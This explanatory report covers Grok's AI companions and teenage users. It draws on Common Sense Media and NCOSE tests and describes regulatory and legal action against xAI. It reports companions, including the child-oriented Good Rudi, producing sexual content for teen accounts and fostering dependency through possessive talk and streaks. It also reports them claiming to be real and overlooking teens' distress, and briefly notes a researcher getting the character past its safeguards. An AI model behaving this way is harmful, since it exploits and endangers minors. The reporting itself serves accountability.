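Most of the evidence from 2025 came from individuals who each tried the companions briefly. Common Sense Media then ran a much wider test from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. It set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried Grok in the iPhone app, on the website and through the @grok account, which replies to people publicly on X. Its testers used free and paid plans and tried text, voice, images, video and companions, with Kids Mode on and off.

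Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and told parents not to let teenagers use it. In its press release of 27 January 2026, Robbie Torney, who runs its AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen".

### What a teenager could reach

A teenager's access to the companions depended on where they opened Grok and what they typed when they signed up.

| | True birth date in the app | Adult birth date in the app | Website |
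|---|---|---|---|
| Did Grok ask for an age? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companions | Good Rudi only | All, including the adult ones | All, including the adult ones |
| Text chat | Default mode only | All modes | All modes |
| Voice | Children's stories and trivia | All modes | All modes |

The app's restrictions worked only if a child answered the age question honestly. By January 2026, xAI had added the companions to the website without that question.

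Grok kept giving testers access to adult material even when they talked about classes, parents and being underage. Occasionally it asked whether the user was 18, and then accepted the answer. Journalists had found much the same with Ani in 2025. Common Sense Media praised Grok for following long conversations well, so the model was keeping track of what people told it, but xAI didn't use that information to decide who was probably a child.

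Still, xAI had tightened access to Ani since July 2025, when TIME reported that a user could reach the character in Kids Mode. By January, an account with a stated age under 18 could not reach Ani, at least through the character menu. Torney's summary that "Kids Mode doesn't work" is therefore too sweeping for the companions. It is fairer for the rest of the app, where testers in Kids Mode could still generate sexualised images and where Grok used sexually violent language with a 14-year-old's account.

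### Good Rudi in long conversations

The most serious finding about the companions concerned Good Rudi, the red panda that xAI offered to teenagers. In prolonged conversations, it began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and produce explicit sexual content. It also engaged in simulated relationships and erotic roleplay with testers while Kids Mode was on. A teenager who gave their true age, stayed in Kids Mode and chose Good Rudi could still end up in the kind of conversation that the age setting was supposed to prevent.

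Common Sense Media doesn't explain why this happened. One plausible reason is that little besides the prompt separates the characters, and language models often follow their opening instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. That could explain the sexual content, but the change of voice seems more like a fault in how the app keeps its characters separate. Torney suggested something similar in TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*. He called the guardrails "brittle" and said that having adult modes at all made the supposedly safer parts of Grok riskier.

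Common Sense Media does not say how many conversations its testers held or how many turned sexual, so it is impossible to tell how often Good Rudi fails in this way. It also does not say how long the failures took, and "eventually" could mean half an hour or a whole evening. The claim that companions "frequently" miss signs of distress also lacks a count of trials.

The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaking (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that most teenagers wouldn't know, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use. But a tester looking for failures may still steer a conversation in ways that a typical 14-year-old would not. The findings apply to Grok as it was on 16 January 2026 and don't rule out later fixes. They come from test accounts, so they show what a teenager could encounter but not how many teenagers did.

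NCOSE reached a similar result with Good Rudi. In its statement of 15 April 2026, one of its researchers reports that the character first offered a childish story but, after "some prompting", told a graphic sexual story about two young adults. The researcher describes getting the character to bypass its safety programming, so the attempt was deliberate, and a child would be unlikely to get the same result by accident. NCOSE doesn't state how many attempts it took, what age was set on the account, or when the test took place.

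Two organisations have now got a character made for children to produce sexual material, so it is unlikely that either result was a fluke. NCOSE's test may also mean that xAI hadn't fixed the problem by spring, but only if the researcher ran it after January. Haley McNamara, by then NCOSE's executive director, asked xAI to immediately stop giving children access to Good Rudi. The statement includes no reply from xAI.

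NCOSE had already put Grok on its 2026 Dirty Dozen List, published on 31 March. The list, an annual campaign, names 12 "mainstream contributors" to sexual exploitation and has no legal force. On its page about the listing, *Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, NCOSE accuses xAI of building chatbots "to normalize rape, sexual violence, and prostitution/sex trafficking". A test of one character can't establish that xAI had this purpose or that its chatbots have this effect on society.

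### How the companions keep people talking

Common Sense Media also looked at what brings users back. Testers found that keeping up a "streak", which in most apps means using the product on consecutive days, unlocked clothing for a companion. Spending time with the character and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level.

A streak gives people a reason to open the app even on days when they have nothing to say, which the points Ani awards for compliments and confidences do not. It also gives them something to lose by taking a break.

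The app also sent push notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Unlike the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied, these can reach someone who has already left the app, perhaps at school or at dinner with their family.

Companions were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends, and spoke with unearned authority about the user's life. Some said they were "real" and thought about the user when the user was away. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed at once and didn't mention sleep.

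Common Sense Media concludes that xAI designed these features to create dependency. xAI clearly designed them to increase use, and it had a financial reason to, since full access to the companions was a paid feature. But the testers documented features and replies without following any users over time, so their tests don't show whether the features make teenagers dependent.

The findings on distress are more worrying because the harm could be more immediate. When testers using teenage accounts described troubling feelings, the companions emphasised their own company, with lines such as "We'll find the colors together", and often failed to suggest a parent, a school counsellor or a crisis line. Good Rudi had the same problem. A friendly reply may comfort someone having a bad day, but for a teenager in danger it could replace a conversation with somebody able to help.

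### The federal inquiry and California's law

US authorities have done much less about companions than about Grok's images of real people. The main federal step was an inquiry into companion chatbots, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened in September 2025, two months after Ani's launch. The FTC sent orders to seven companies: xAI, Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI and Snap.

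The agency asked how each company makes money from engagement, develops and approves its characters, tests for harm before and after release, and enforces its age limits. It also asked what companies tell parents and how they use personal information from conversations. To answer these questions about Ani, xAI would have to say who approved a jealous and sexually explicit girlfriend character and what happens to the private information users share with the character.

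The FTC's inquiry covers xAI but doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. The agency opened it under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The study can't by itself produce a fine or force xAI to change Ani, but the FTC could use what it learns to bring a separate case.

California went further with Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that offer Californians a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Ani fits that description, so the law covers xAI.

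Under the law, a company must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If it *knows* a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

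The word "knows" matters for Grok because the website, unlike the app, didn't ask for users' ages. If a 15-year-old enters a true birth date in the app, xAI knows their stated age, but it could argue that it doesn't know the age of a 15-year-old on the website. The law's protections for minors may therefore be weakest on the website, where Common Sense Media found that teenagers could reach everything. xAI would have a harder time making that argument if a teenager mentioned their age in conversation, but a court would have to decide what counts as knowledge.

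The rule on sexual content covers only images and direct encouragement, so a sexual story that Good Rudi tells in words might not break it. The suicide protocol seems more relevant to the published tests, because companions reportedly often missed signs of distress. But those tests don't show whether xAI had a protocol, or whether the companions failed to follow one.

### The lawsuits over images of real people

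The official action in 2026 was mostly about sexual images made with Grok, rather than Ani. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, Grok made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025. People used it to undress women and children in photographs. Common Sense Media notes that by early January, requests for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour. Unlike private chats with Ani, a fictional character, these images had real victims and often appeared publicly on X.

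Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying users, and on 15 January it restricted the @grok account from editing pictures of real people. Common Sense Media's testers found they could still make revealing deepfakes fairly easily, even with a free account. Apple privately warned xAI over the images in 2026, but the app stayed in the App Store.

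California's attorney general opened an investigation into the images on 14 January. That month, 35 state attorneys general also wrote to xAI, objecting mainly to nonconsensual images, according to the law firm Kelley Drye in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also criticised the company for developing both its text and image models to include explicit content. That complaint is broad enough to cover Ani, although she wasn't the reason for the letter.

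Baltimore sued on 24 March, arguing that xAI had broken the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Virginia and Oregon each filed a similar suit on 23 November under their own consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. In its complaint, the state criticises published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage.

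Press coverage of these cases quotes no allegation about Ani or the other companions. Oregon accuses the company of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images, according to the state's official announcement of its case, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026). Some reports used "spicy mode" for the stage at which Ani appears in lingerie, but Virginia's lawsuit uses it for a setting "built to produce nudity" in generated images.

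New Mexico's lawsuit comes closest to addressing the companions, though its central allegation is again about images. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed the 83-page complaint on 1 December. The state is suing Musk personally as well as his companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) quotes a passage accusing Grok of producing sexual abuse material that depicts "real children living in the State".

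New Mexico also alleges that the companies designed Grok and X to attract and keep underage users, including children under 13. According to Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, the complaint lists homework help and "emotionally responsive" conversations among the features that did this, and accuses the companies of lacking effective age verification and parental consent. Such conversations could be with Ani, Good Rudi or the ordinary chatbot. The state wants a permanent ban on the practices it describes, so a win on this claim could force xAI to check ages before letting anyone talk to a companion, which a win on the images alone probably wouldn't do.

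xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, has defended its image generator, Grok Imagine. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, a spokesperson responded to the Virginia and Oregon suits by saying that "protecting children is non-negotiable". The spokesperson blamed people who had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked to get around the safeguards, and said that the company had promptly tightened them. This defence doesn't carry over well to the companions. A user who had a sexual conversation with Ani was using the character as xAI had written it, and Common Sense Media saw Good Rudi fail without sophisticated jailbreaking.

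### The position in December 2026

It is unclear whether xAI still offers Ani. An undated Common Sense Media review page from 2026 lists "many AI companions" capable of erotic roleplay, but xAI's App Store description no longer mentioned them by late November, a week after Apple's new rule on sexual companions took effect. xAI may have withdrawn the characters, made them less sexual, or just stopped advertising them. xAI is not known to have announced Ani's removal.

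Grok's last known Apple rating is 16+. If Ani is still in the app and still flirts, the new rule requires a rating of 18+, though xAI has until January 2027 to answer Apple's question.

There is no sign that xAI has introduced a stronger age check. In April, NCOSE found that Grok relied on a self-reported birth year that users could easily change. Common Sense Media also says on its review page that a self-reported birth date is the only requirement, and that xAI doesn't enforce its rule that teenagers need a parent's permission.

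A stricter check could drive away some adult users, who may not want to show an identity document before a sexual conversation. This group could be large, given the June 2026 report that NSFW uses made up most of Grok's traffic. That figure doesn't show how many of the users were under 18.
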